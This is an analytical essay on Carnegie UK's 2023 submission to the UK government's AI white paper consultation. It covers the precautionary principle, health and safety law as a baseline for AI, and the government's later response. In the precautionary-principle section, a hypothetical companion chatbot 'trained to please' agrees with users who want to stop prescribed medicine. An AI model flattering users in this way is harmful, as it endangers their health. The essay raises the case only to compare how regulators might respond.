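# Carnegie UK's response to the UK government's 2023 AI regulation white paper

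## Carnegie UK, the white paper and the June 2023 submission

In June 2023 the charity Carnegie UK responded to a British government consultation on how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The government had set out its plan three months earlier in a white paper, a policy statement that may or may not lead to legislation. The government wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, under five principles with no legal force, and it wanted more evidence before passing any new law. Carnegie UK (2023) called this approach "fundamentally flawed". It argued that ministers were neglecting a good deal of British law that already applied to AI, and that the harms would be entrenched by the time regulators had gathered their evidence.

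Carnegie UK had worked on social media before it turned to AI. Over the previous five years, a small group there had developed the idea behind the UK's Online Safety Bill. In the submission, the group applied the same idea to AI and quoted its own earlier papers at length.

### The charity and the duty of care

The Scottish-American industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded the Carnegie UK Trust in 1913 to improve the wellbeing of people in Great Britain and Ireland, a purpose broad enough to include work on social media a century later. Three people did most of its work on online harm. Lorna Woods was professor of internet law at the University of Essex and a former solicitor. William Perrin, a trustee of the charity, had worked on technology policy in government and played a leading part in creating Ofcom, the communications regulator. Maeve Walsh, another former civil servant, joined them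 in autumn 2018. Walsh, interviewed by Bowie (2024) in *Meet Maeve Walsh*, traced Perrin's interest to a meeting she had convened with children's charities, where the general view was that nobody could regulate the internet.

Woods and Perrin started publishing their alternative in unpaid blog posts in February 2018. *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) set out the full scheme in April 2019. It proposed that Parliament place a "statutory duty of care" on most companies whose social media or messaging services people use in the UK.

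A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming other people. It comes from the law of negligence, where an injured person has to show that the defendant owed the duty, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that was not too remote. Parliament can also write such a duty into an Act, specify who owes it to whom, and have a regulator enforce it. The regulator then assesses whether the company took enough care, and does not have to prove that a particular failing hurt a particular person.

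The model was the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (the 1974 Act), under which employers must protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer may therefore leave out a precaution whose cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk, and is not liable for a danger that nobody knew about. For social media, Woods and Perrin proposed a cycle borrowed from pollution control, in which a test for a harm is agreed and run, the company spends money to reduce the harm, and the test is repeated. Ofcom would run the regime, funded by the companies it regulated, and could fine them a share of their turnover.

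They described the approach as "systemic", meaning that the duty applies to how a company designs and runs its service, not to individual posts. *Is the regime systemic?*, a Carnegie UK comment on the draft Online Safety Bill, gives the example of a post about self-harm that breaks no law. On its own, the post may do too little damage to trigger a rule about harmful content, but a service whose software repeatedly sends similar posts to the same person may do serious damage. A regulator would miss this if it judged posts one at a time, but might catch it by asking how the company's software chooses posts and whether the company ever assessed the risk.

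The government took up the duty of care in 2019, but the idea changed as it passed through Whitehall and Parliament. Carnegie UK Trust objected in its *Response to The Online Harms White Paper* (2019) that ministers had arranged their proposed codes of practice around eleven types of content and relied heavily on taking material down. The draft Bill of 2021 had several separate safety duties and no general one above them. Carnegie UK told the parliamentary committee examining it that the duty of care would be "only partially effective" in that form, and asked ministers to put a general duty over the rest, but they did not. In autumn 2022 the government also cut a large part of the Bill that dealt with harm to adults.

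In *The dangers of pluralisation* (The Policymaker, 2024), Woods and Rys Farthing wrote that one overarching duty had become a set of overlapping ones, each tied to a kind of content, such as illegal material or material that is risky for children. They object partly because a duty that begins with content applies late. A company decides how its recommendation software will work before the service has any content to classify. In June 2023, when the Bill was near the end of its passage, Carnegie UK said only that the government had adopted its proposal "in part". It urged ministers not to repeat with AI the mistakes it thought they had made over online safety.

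### The white paper

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) on 29 March 2023, under Rishi Sunak's Conservative administration. Its core is a set of five principles for regulators to apply:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably and securely, and someone should keep assessing their risks for as long as they are in use.
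- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to learn when and how an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from development to use.
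- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

The principles would not have legal force at first. The UK government wrote that "new rigid and onerous legislative requirements" on businesses could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond quickly to later advances. Instead, each regulator would interpret the principles for its own field and issue guidance, using its existing powers and funding. People harmed by AI would gain no new rights or routes to redress at this stage.

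The government also declined to write a rigid legal definition of AI, because it intended to regulate uses and outcomes. In its example, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar program used in medical diagnosis. Carnegie UK had little reason to disagree, since it had argued for the duty of care on the grounds that a law about outcomes lasts longer than a law about a technology.

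Some regulators had warned that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles. In response, the government suggested a new duty requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles. This is very different from a duty of care, which would require companies to act to prevent harm. A regulator would have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but could still decide that one of them called for no action in its field. Ministers expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, when parliamentary time allowed, and said they would drop it if monitoring showed that the principles worked without it.

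The government planned a group of central functions to keep the scheme coherent, and would at first run them itself. Officials would monitor how well the framework worked, assess AI risks across the economy, and look ahead for new developments and gaps in the law. They would also support trial schemes for new products, educate businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with foreign ones. The government did not plan a new AI regulator, because ministers thought one would bring "complexity and confusion" and undermine existing expert bodies.

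The UK government's decision to wait relied on a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, its former chief scientist, who had warned that regulating AI too early could stifle innovation. The government said it needed stronger evidence before deciding on any statutory intervention. Carnegie UK criticised the decision to wait more strongly than any other part of the plan.

### The submission

Carnegie UK's reply runs to 31 numbered paragraphs over seven pages. No individual signed it, though Walsh was the contact and much of the argument comes from Woods and Perrin's earlier work. Carnegie UK thought that events had already overtaken the white paper, among them the Prime Minister's own turn to more cautious language, and so it declined to go through the text line by line. It offered some high-level observations and five requests to the government:

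1. Build a long-term approach on the precautionary principle, in the version that an official risk group, the Inter-Departmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), published in 2002 for decisions that cannot wait for scientific certainty.
2. Work out quickly which existing and planned laws already reach AI, and map the gaps where harm may emerge, especially through algorithms.
3. Fund and coordinate regulators more robustly than the white paper envisaged.
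4. Make good the apparent lack of civil society involvement in AI policy.
5. Keep developing the UK's proposals as other countries bring in their own laws.

The submission devotes 17 of its 31 paragraphs to precaution and existing law, and two to civil society. Its most concrete claim, made in support of the second request, is that section 6 of the 1974 Act already requires anyone who supplies AI for use at work to make sure it is safe.

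Carnegie UK mainly wanted the government to apply an existing legal duty and to act on early signs of harm. It agreed outright that the UK needed no new AI regulator, quoting the white paper's sentence on the point. It did not call for an AI Act in the submission, or for the five principles to become law.

Carnegie UK also did not answer the consultation's question about the due-regard duty, or mention the duty at all. The government had asked whether such a duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates, and then whether some other statutory measure would be more effective. Carnegie UK did not present its praise of the 1974 Act, or its doubts about whether regulators had the powers to cooperate, as an answer to the second question, though either could be read as an indirect one. The omission is a little odd, because Carnegie UK had spent five years on the drafting of statutory duties,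 and the due-regard duty was the closest the white paper came to promising legislation.

### How the government counted the answers

The consultation closed on 21 June 2023 after twelve weeks. It contained 33 questions, 12 of which had fixed options. The government published its formal response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 6 February 2024. According to an annex to that response, the government received 409 written responses and removed 50 that were duplicates, blank or spam. Of the 359 it analysed, 209 came through an online survey and 150 by email.

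| How the response arrived | Received | Analysed | Counted in the proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online survey | 232 | 209 | Yes |
| Email, following the survey's questions | 89 | 66 | Yes |
| Email, not following the questions | 88 | 84 | No |
| Total | 409 | 359 | |

Officials read the 84 responses in the third row individually and used them "where relevant" in the written summaries, but left them out of all percentages and proportions because those responses did not explicitly answer the questions. So when the UK government reports that "a majority" of respondents held some view, it means more than half of those who answered that question, and at most 275 did.

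That rule is defensible, since officials cannot choose an answer for a respondent who gave none. But it left nearly a quarter of the responses analysed out of the numerical results, and organisations that thought the government was asking the wrong questions were more likely to be left out than those content with the questions.

Carnegie UK's submission was probably among the 84 responses sent by email. The government did not publish a list of email respondents, but Carnegie UK is not among the 207 survey respondents it named, and the submission does not follow the numbered questions. Two other survey respondents gave no name.

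Carnegie UK closed its online harms programme before the government replied to the submission. According to Carnegie UK's *Online Harms And A Statutory Duty Of Care (archive)*, the programme closed in October 2023, the same month that the Online Safety Act became law. In November, the University of Essex's *Essex law experts to help implement landmark Online Safety Act* (2023) introduced Woods and Walsh, from the team behind the submission, as the leaders of a new Online Safety Act Network, which helps charities and campaigners follow how Ofcom puts the Act into practice. Walsh still directed the network in March 2026, when she put its membership at more than 80 organisations and individuals in *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Woods was by then an adviser to it. Two months after Labour took office in 2024, Walsh also told Bowie that the new government should be more assertive in regulating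 AI.

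## Acting before the evidence is complete: the precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, a government may act against a serious threat before scientists have settled how large the threat is. Carnegie UK's *Response to AI Strategy White Paper* (2023) argues for the principle in eight paragraphs near the start. The first of the charity's five requests was to base AI regulation on it.

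### Why the evidence might come too late

The argument starts from the fact that companies change online services almost continuously. The usual way to show that a product causes harm is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers give the product to one randomly chosen group and withhold it from another. A long trial takes years, so they would end up reporting on a version of the service that nobody uses any more. Opponents of regulation can then object, as they did over social media, that the evidence shows only a correlation.

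Meanwhile the product and its harms spread, and Carnegie UK expected those harms to become entrenched. It thought dividing the work between sectors would make this worse, because the government would try to make the results consistent only afterwards. If that is right, regulators need a rule for deciding when incomplete evidence is enough to act on.

The fact that software changes quickly is a weaker reason to expect missing evidence than it seems. A company that constantly updates its product can also show two versions to randomly chosen users and compare the results within days, as many routinely do. Such tests miss harms that build up over years, but they mean that companies have, or could produce, some of the missing evidence, which is a good argument for making them supply it. The submission also gave no example of an AI harm that had already become entrenched.

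### The ILGRA test

The rule that Carnegie UK proposed came from ILGRA, whose purpose was to make the government's handling of risk more consistent. Ministers agreed to the publication of ILGRA's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002). It advises departments to apply the principle when two conditions hold, judged on the best scientific advice they can get in the time available:

- There is good reason to think that something may harm the health of people, animals or plants, or damage the environment.
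- The consequences or their likelihood are so uncertain that nobody can assess the risk confidently enough to base a decision on it.

A "good reason" can be direct evidence, evidence from a similar product or activity, or a sound theory of how the harm would happen. The harm does not have to be likely. Officials then make assumptions about what could happen, usually including a most likely case and a worst case, and base an ordinary risk assessment on them. If the damage would be irreversible, they give more weight to its severity than to its probability. Their response should be proportionate, and they should review it when better information arrives.

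Normally a regulator has to justify interfering with a business. Under the principle, the burden of proof moves towards whoever creates the hazard, who should at least provide the information needed for a decision. ILGRA left departments to decide how much further it should move in each field. It also distinguished three degrees of precaution:

| | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Regulators need positive evidence of risk and a measure that is clearly worth its cost | As under weak precaution, but regulators can shift the burden case by case | Whoever creates the risk must show that the activity is safe |
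| Bans | Very rare | Possible as a last resort | Likely |
| Public concern | Carries no weight | Matters | Dominates |

ILGRA's own advice matches the middle column. Carnegie UK summed it up by saying that a potentially harmful activity could proceed "at risk", which is a fair description, though the phrase is not ILGRA's. A company could keep selling the product while helping to find out how dangerous it was, and the regulator could tighten or relax the conditions as evidence came in.

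The test fits AI imperfectly. It covers health and the environment, so biased hiring software or a loss of privacy would fall outside its wording. In its submission, Carnegie UK was concerned with "individual and societal" harm but did not explain how to extend the test that far. It also described ILGRA as focusing particularly on novel harms, but ILGRA listed novelty as a separate reason for caution, which can apply even when the science is fairly certain.

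The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises the evidence behind proposed regulations, later issued guidance on using the test. It warned that officials who read the two conditions without the rest of ILGRA's paper could use them to support any intervention, even where there was little sign of a problem. It said that weak evidence alone does not justify precaution, and that a department must show it is unlikely to be able to assess the risk in time to intervene effectively. Carnegie UK made a similar claim about AI in general, but a department would have to demonstrate this for the particular harm it wanted to prevent.

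### A hypothetical chatbot under both approaches

Suppose a company sells a chatbot as a companion for lonely adults. A million people use it, and the company changes the software every two weeks. Within a year, doctors report that 40 patients stopped taking prescribed medicine after long conversations with it.

Under the ILGRA test, the reports give officials good reason to suspect harm. There is also a plausible explanation, since a system trained to please its users may agree with someone who wants to stop treatment. But nobody knows whether 40 is more than one would expect among a million people, some of them already ill. If the company's records could settle the question quickly, officials following the RPC's guidance would check those first. If not, they would set out scenarios, from the most likely, in which a few people miss some doses and recover, to the worst, in which some die.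 A proportionate response might require the company to hand over anonymised records, test each major update for this failure, and direct users who mention stopping their medicine to a doctor. The chatbot would stay on sale, and the regulator would review the conditions after six months.

Under the white paper, each regulator would first ask whether the chatbot fell within its existing powers. If the company claimed that the chatbot treated an illness, the medicines regulator might class it as a medical device and act at once, and the two approaches could have the same result. If the company claimed only that the chatbot provided companionship, there might be no regulator clearly responsible for its effects on health. The government's central monitoring team would then record a possible gap, gather more evidence and advise ministers on whether to change the law.

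So the approaches differ when the reports are plausible but unproven and no regulator clearly has the power to act. The ILGRA test pushes officials to decide at that point and makes the company provide the evidence. The white paper did not say how much evidence would be enough to act, and it left the state to collect most of it.

Carnegie UK was slightly unfair to call this "wait and see". According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, a precautionary approach generally rules out waiting to see what happens, but it can include active waiting with continuous monitoring and assessment. The white paper promised monitoring. ILGRA's paper is only guidance and gives nobody new powers. If no regulator could legally demand the chatbot company's records, meeting both conditions of the test would not give one that power.

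### BSE, GM food and nanotechnology

Carnegie UK compared the alarm over AI with earlier British scares about BSE ("mad cow disease"), genetically modified food and nanotechnology. It called the AI alarm a "moral panic", by which it meant that scientists had failed to explain the risks and the media had amplified them, whether real or imagined. It argued that the earlier scares had damaged the economy, and the ILGRA paper came out of an effort to let science and business proceed without losing the public's confidence.

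"Moral panic" is an odd phrase to use in a request for precaution, because it usually means alarm out of proportion to the threat. If alarm about AI is disproportionate, ministers have a reason to wait. But the request is consistent if panic is less likely when a government visibly responds to early evidence. ILGRA similarly thought that precaution could encourage innovation by reassuring people that suitable controls were in place. The submission only hints at this argument.

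BSE does not fit the description well. Vets identified the disease in British cattle in 1986, and for years ministers assured the public that beef was safe to eat. In 1996 they announced a probable link with variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease that has since killed more than 170 people in Britain. Lord Phillips's official inquiry found that the government had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The case is a strong argument for precaution and against dismissing early concern as panic.

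By contrast, scientists have not found that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. Nanotechnology is also a poor fit, because of its timing. Carnegie UK placed all three scares in the late 1990s, but the British argument over nanotechnology peaked in about 2003 and 2004, after ILGRA had published its paper.

In 2002 ILGRA cited BSE and genetic modification as examples of hazards on which science could not yet give a conclusive answer. Only later evidence distinguished the two. The test would have called for precaution in both cases, with some drawbacks in the case of GM food, so it matters a great deal whether officials actually relax their measures as the evidence improves.

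The history does not show which of the two AI resembles. A closer comparison would need the kind of detail found in the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which drew on case studies covering 1896 to 2000. Its editors asked when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do. Carnegie UK did not trace any AI product in that way.

### The dispute with Sir Patrick Vallance

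Carnegie UK could not understand why Vallance's review had overlooked ILGRA's work and, in its view, abandoned years of practice in managing scientific risk. The review does not mention ILGRA or precaution, but its remit was narrow. According to Vallance's letter to the Chancellor (2023), his task was to find opportunities for "pro-innovation regulation" in sectors that could attract investment and help businesses grow.

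In *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, Vallance (2023) wrote that "the industry view is clear" that regulating emerging digital technologies too early is the greater risk. He repeated this near the end as a message from industry, and recommended that regulators build their expertise so that they could shape the rules "at the right time".

The UK Government's *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance's Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023) then listed the warning as one of Vallance's recommendations, without attributing it to industry. By the end of the month, the white paper was relying on it as his own warning about AI, although it had begun as companies' opinion about digital technology in general. Companies know how delay harms them, but they also have an interest in light regulation. Vallance did want quick action on AI itself. He saw a window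 of 12 to 24 months to attract AI companies, and wanted several regulators to open a joint testing scheme within six months.

Carnegie UK disagreed most sharply with Vallance over drones. Vallance advised the government to work with the Civil Aviation Authority on an operating standard, "moving away from relying on operators to prove they are safe". Carnegie UK objected that this shifted the burden of proof away from the people creating the risk. It said the change was contrary to ILGRA's advice and economically inefficient under the "polluter pays" rule, by which whoever creates a risk bears the cost of controlling it.

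That is a fair reading of Vallance's sentence, but the appeal to ILGRA is weak. ILGRA shifts the burden only where the risk is too uncertain to assess, and aviation regulators know a good deal about collisions and falling aircraft. ILGRA also allows other arrangements, such as the one for pesticides, where the applicant supplies the scientific evidence but the regulator assesses the risk and shows that the level of safety is acceptable.

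The change may also have been smaller than it sounded. Vallance's model was a ten-step Swiss-led method for assessing the risk of a drone flight, and the UK Government agreed to encourage the aviation authority to adopt it. Operators who use the method must still make a safety case, but they no longer have to work out from scratch what it should contain. The polluter-pays objection is stronger, because somebody has to pay for developing and maintaining the standard.

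Vallance also made a good case against precaution in general. Excessive caution can lead to deaths as well as financial losses, and he thought it was keeping drones from doing jobs that are dangerous for people. Regulators have little incentive to notice this because, as Vallance observed, they get no clear reward for authorising something new. That can lead them to keep reducing risk even when doing so holds back innovation. Lord Willetts, chair of the government's Regulatory Innovation Office, has since made a similar complaint. King's College London's *Lord Willetts sets out vision for pro-innovation regulation to boost UK growth* lists "excessive caution on risk" among the problems he identified, along with regulators' difficulty in assessing wider benefits.

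Carnegie UK answers that this applies to a cruder kind of precaution that stops things. The ILGRA paper says that precaution should not be an obstacle to innovation and that officials should examine the costs of both acting and not acting. Science for Environment Policy's *Precautionary principle* (2019), a European Commission briefing, describes ILGRA's approach as "an enabling principle".

The reply is effective against the charge that precaution means prohibition, but less effective against the complaint about delay. ILGRA's own examples of a shifted burden of proof are the licensing schemes for nuclear power and pesticides, under which nobody may go ahead without approval. Even where a product stays on sale, a small company may be unable to afford the evidence a regulator demands.

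### The government's reasons for waiting

The main text of the UK government's February 2024 response does not mention the precautionary principle. The government accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures for AI, but said it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". It argued that acting before it understood the risks could stifle innovation, and might produce rules that failed to reduce the risks or soon went out of date.

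It then set out conditions for legislating. Existing safeguards would have to be inadequate, and ministers would need to have identified a targeted remedy. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. They would need to be confident that a new law would significantly reduce the risk without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

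Under ILGRA's test, a lack of confidence about a serious risk is a reason to act, whereas the government treated it as a reason to hold off legislating. The two positions are not fully comparable, because ILGRA had in mind everything from publicity and research to a ban, while the government was discussing new law. Carnegie UK feared that harms would become entrenched, and the government feared that bad rules would. ILGRA's remedy for a mistaken measure is to review it, and a regulator's guidance is easier to review than an Act of Parliament.

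The government came closest to precaution when it discussed the most powerful general-purpose models. It admitted that it did not fully understand what they could do, and assigned its new AI Safety Institute to test them. It also accepted that "controls might need to be in place before a model's capability is known". Officials might then have to estimate capability from indirect measures, such as the computing power used in training. This is very like ILGRA's method of acting on a cautious assumption until better evidence arrives. But the government was considering this approach only for future rules on a small number of developers, which would probably not have included the maker of the hypothetical companion chatbot.

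## Existing safety law as the baseline for AI

ILGRA's test would have given officials a reason to act early on AI, but no new powers. Carnegie UK thought that health and safety law had provided a suitable power since 1974. It wanted ministers to treat that law as the "baseline regulation" for AI, remind industry that it applied, and build their other plans on top of it.

### The cost that companies do not bear

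Carnegie UK's response repeats much of the economic argument it had made six months earlier in evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (Carnegie UK, 2022). A company that uses AI pays for the software, but if the software injures a worker, a customer or a passer-by, much of the cost falls on that person. Economists call this an external cost, and the company has little reason to count it when deciding how much to spend on safety.

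Suppose a fault in a warehouse's software causes injuries costing £100,000 a year, of which the company bears £10,000. A fix would cost £60,000 a year. Society would gain from the fix, but the company would lose £50,000 a year by making it. A legal duty to prevent the injuries, backed by fines, changes the company's calculation. The regulator does not need to know how the software works, and the duty is the same whether or not the company uses AI.

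Carnegie UK applied the same reasoning to suppliers. If the supplier has to test a product, the business that created the risk pays for the testing, and buyers who could not test the product properly do not have to try. It also assumed that insurers would push suppliers to test, but gave no evidence for this.

The argument is weaker for workplaces than for other settings because British employers must already insure themselves against claims by injured employees, so they bear part of the cost. Customers and third parties have less of this protection, and the 1974 Act also does the least for them.

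### What the 1974 Act requires

Three of the general duties in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* matter most for AI:

- **Section 2.** Employers must protect the health, safety and welfare of their employees at work.
- **Section 3.** Employers must run their business in a way that does not expose other people, such as visitors and agency staff, to risks to their health or safety.
- **Section 6.** Anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work must ensure that it is safe, carry out the testing this requires, and give users the information they need.

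Each safety duty applies only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means a company can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. In the warehouse example, the company would probably have to make a fix costing £150,000 a year to prevent £100,000 of harm, because that cost is not grossly disproportionate. It could refuse a fix costing £2 million. The Act therefore requires more than returning external costs to the companies that cause them, so Carnegie UK's description of it as economically efficient is only roughly right.

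If a regulator prosecutes, section 40 requires the company to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Carnegie UK admired the shifted burden of proof in ILGRA's paper but did not mention section 40, which is a working example of it.

The testing duty has the same limit, because a supplier only has to do the testing that its safety duty requires. In 1974 that safety duty covered an article "when properly used". Under the current wording of section 6, the article must be safe whenever someone at work is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining it. The current wording is useful for AI because people often use a general tool in ways its maker did not recommend.

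The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's main workplace safety regulator, enforces section 6, and fines for breaking it are unlimited. But HSE says the section applies only where more specific product safety law does not, so a new industrial robot would normally come under separate machinery rules.

### The ministerial answer of 2018

Carnegie UK's claim that section 6 covers AI rests on one written answer in Parliament. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer who was working with the charity, tabled the question (HL8200) on 23 May 2018. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, he asked about software that controls physical things in the workplace, software that designs articles for use there, and software that supports human decisions affecting people's health and safety. He also asked whether testing regimes existed for each kind.

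Baroness Buscombe, a work and pensions minister, replied on 5 June that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software". She added that the Act does not prescribe particular tests and that suppliers must develop tests good enough to show that their products are safe.

The minister's answer is clear, and Carnegie UK had good reason to complain that it had "languished in obscurity". But the answer did not deal with the three kinds of software separately, it left out the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", and it does not bind a court.

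A court would have to start from the Act's definitions. Pinsent Masons (2018), a law firm, explains that an "article for use at work" means plant designed for people to use at work, or a component of it, and that plant means machinery, equipment or appliances. Software that steers a forklift truck fits this definition easily, but to include a program that recommends shift patterns on a manager's screen, a court would have to accept that the program is itself equipment. Carnegie UK cited no judgment on this question.

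The government has not been keen to apply its own 2018 answer. In a later House of Lords question, also on Parallel Parliament, a peer asked what section 6 testing suppliers had done on the AI software used in the Department for Work and Pensions, which had given that answer. The government promised to cooperate with other departments, and with HSE where appropriate, but named no tests.

### One model in three products

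Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose language model. A British software firm uses it to build a tool that plans shifts and assigns jobs in warehouses, and a logistics company buys the tool. The tool meets its targets by giving the heaviest lifting to the fastest workers at the end of long shifts, and some of those workers injure their backs.

If section 6 covers the tool, the software firm must test it before selling it and tell buyers about its limits. The firm could simulate busy periods and check the plans for excessive lifting, missed breaks and people crossing the paths of vehicles. Section 2 separately requires the logistics company to assess the tool in its own building, and the company could let supervisors overrule a plan. Section 3 extends the company's responsibility to agency workers and visiting lorry drivers. Local councils inspect many warehouses, and either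 the council or HSE could act before anyone was hurt.

The American developer's position is less certain. Its model might count as a component of the tool, but the developer did not design it for warehouses. Importers have a duty too, so when a manufacturer is abroad, the regulator can usually pursue somebody in Britain, but it is hard to say who has imported a model that runs on a server in Virginia.

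If the developer offers the same model to the public as a chatbot, section 6 no longer applies, because it is aimed at articles for use at work, "not at consumer products" (Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). The wording of section 3 is broad enough to cover a business that endangers the public, but applying it to a chatbot's advice would stretch a workplace law a long way. In evidence to a House of Lords committee in September 2023, Carnegie UK (2023) suggested that consumer protection law might be relevant. That law mainly gives buyers a remedy after something has gone wrong, and sets no clear duty to test a chatbot for safety before release.

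Finally, suppose the software firm uses the model to shortlist job applicants, and the model rejects people because of their race. This is a serious harm, but not to anyone's health or safety in the ordinary sense, so the 1974 Act does not require anyone to test for it. Equality and data protection law apply instead.

The UK government gave a similar example in its February 2024 response. A fictional accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool built on a foreign model. The model's developer trained it on biased employment records, but equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, and the tool's supplier only in limited circumstances.

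In its September evidence, Carnegie UK cited the 2020 *Bridges* case, in which the court said South Wales Police should have checked its facial recognition software for bias. But the judgment relied on an equality duty that applies to public authorities, so it would not help much against a private accountancy firm.

Existing law therefore provides the baseline Carnegie UK describes, but a narrow one. In 2022 Carnegie UK had suggested more broadly that the approach behind the 1974 Act could serve as a "base-level principle across the use of AI generally". It said in the same evidence that using the Act as the baseline would avoid the need for AI-specific primary legislation. These claims are hard to reconcile, because ministers can apply the Act to workplaces as it stands, but extending its testing duty to consumer chatbots or recruitment would require Parliament to change the law.

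### What the white paper left out

Carnegie UK complained in June 2023 that the white paper did not mention "cross-cutting protections" such as the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It was right about the Act, because the government named neither the Act nor the Health and Safety Executive in the white paper, even though it discussed physical harm and the use of AI at work.

The wider complaint was unfair. The white paper has a box on existing law that covers the Equality Act, data protection, product safety, consumer rights and tort (the part of civil law under which people can sue for harm). Equality and data protection law both apply across sectors. Carnegie UK overstated its case further in September, when it told the Lords committee that the white paper did not address existing general laws.

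The omission still mattered. The government called existing law a "complex patchwork" and warned that AI might create safety risks that no current rule addressed, yet it gave no sign of having considered a general duty that one of its own ministers had applied to AI five years earlier. In February 2024 it did ask HSE, among other regulators, to publish its plans for AI.

### The bills before Parliament

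Carnegie UK also asked whether DSIT had examined the bills then before Parliament "through an AI-lens", looking at their combined effect and the gaps between them. It named four:

| Bill in June 2023 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Online Safety Bill | Became law in October 2023 |
| Data Protection and Digital Information Bill | Lapsed before the 2024 election; Labour revived much of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |
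| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill | Became law in May 2024 |
| Media Bill | Became law in May 2024 |

Carnegie UK called the bills "vital pieces of the foundation" for AI regulation, which was too generous. The Media Bill was mostly about broadcasting and streaming. The data bill would have loosened one of the main restrictions on AI by widening the circumstances in which organisations could make significant decisions about people without human involvement. People would have kept the right to contest such a decision or ask for a human to intervene. The 2025 Act made a similar change. A useful map would have shown which laws reduced protection as well as which added it.

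The government partly accepted the request. In its 2024 response, it promised to work with departments and regulators to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits, but it did not promise to assess the four bills together.

### Whether existing law was enough

In December 2022 Carnegie UK maintained that "existing legal and regulatory frameworks are sufficient for the governance of AI". By June 2023 it was less sure. It quoted the same sentence again but left out this claim, keeping only the part about sector regulators retaining the lead. It also quoted from its earlier passage about avoiding AI-specific primary legislation, but left out the words about avoiding such legislation.

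In the submission, Carnegie UK instead asked the government to look for gaps, and doubted that regulators had the resources or powers to work together as ministers expected. It did not explain the change. It also repeated its criticism of people who preferred "speculating about new AI laws" to applying existing ones, so it was still not advocating a new AI law.

In February 2024 the government still thought that existing regulators could deal with most AI according to how people used it. It made an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers had the least clear legal responsibilities. These models did not fit within any one regulator's remit, and many regulators struggled to enforce their rules against the companies that built them. The rules usually applied to the businesses using a model, and those businesses might be unable to find or fix its faults. The government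 concluded that developers were "currently unlikely to be impacted by existing rules and laws" in a way that reduced the risks enough.

It acknowledged that data protection, competition and medical device regulators could regulate some developers. But most respondents who answered the question disagreed that existing law would allocate responsibility fairly and effectively.

The government's finding of a gap in existing law is strong evidence against Carnegie UK's position of December 2022, because it came from ministers who wanted to avoid new legislation. Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 offers a partial reply. Unlike equality law, it places duties directly on designers and manufacturers, which is where the government found the gap. It also limits each party's duty to matters within its control, which would ease the government's concern in the white paper that making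 developers answer for every use of their models by other companies would hamper innovation.

Carnegie UK took a similar view in September 2023, saying that developers and the businesses using their models should each be responsible for their own choices. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is a good pattern for such a rule, but as it stands would cover only part of the problem.

Carnegie UK also suggested working towards an international AI testing institute independent of the companies. The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up later that year, was a national body that relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. The government said this body was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe. Under section 6, by contrast, the supplier must do the testing and is responsible for the result.

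### HSE and AI in 2026

HSE now says much of what Carnegie UK wanted the government to say in 2023. HSE says its role includes regulating the use of AI where it affects health and safety in the workplaces HSE covers, as well as AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery and equipment. The trade publication HSE Network (2026) reported in February that the regulator treats AI as covered by existing law, particularly the 1974 Act.

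In Parallel Parliament's *Broadcasting Programmes and Film* (2024), a work and pensions minister said there were no plans to update the Act for technological change. The minister argued, as Carnegie UK did, that the Act remains effective because it sets goals.

Goals are less useful to a supplier that does not know how to meet them. HSE planned to develop and publish guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI, eight years after Baroness Buscombe told suppliers to devise their own tests. It has also reviewed machinery standards and examined the use of AI at sites where a major accident could happen. These steps prepare HSE for enforcement, but they do not settle whether a court would treat scheduling software as an article for use at work.

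The government's general policy also applies at a different stage from section 6. In Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Section 6 applies earlier, when a company designs or supplies the product.

### The Online Safety Act as a test of the model

The Online Safety Act is the closest there has been to a trial of Carnegie UK's approach outside the workplace. In 2022, while the Act was still a Bill, the charity said it could count as AI regulation for one sector because it dealt with recommendation algorithms, filters and automated moderation.

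The Online Safety Act 2023 covers only some chatbots. It applies to a chatbot that is part of a service where users share content with one another, searches several websites, or can generate pornography. A chatbot that talks privately to one person and relies only on its own model can fall outside the Act, even if it encourages that person to self-harm. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

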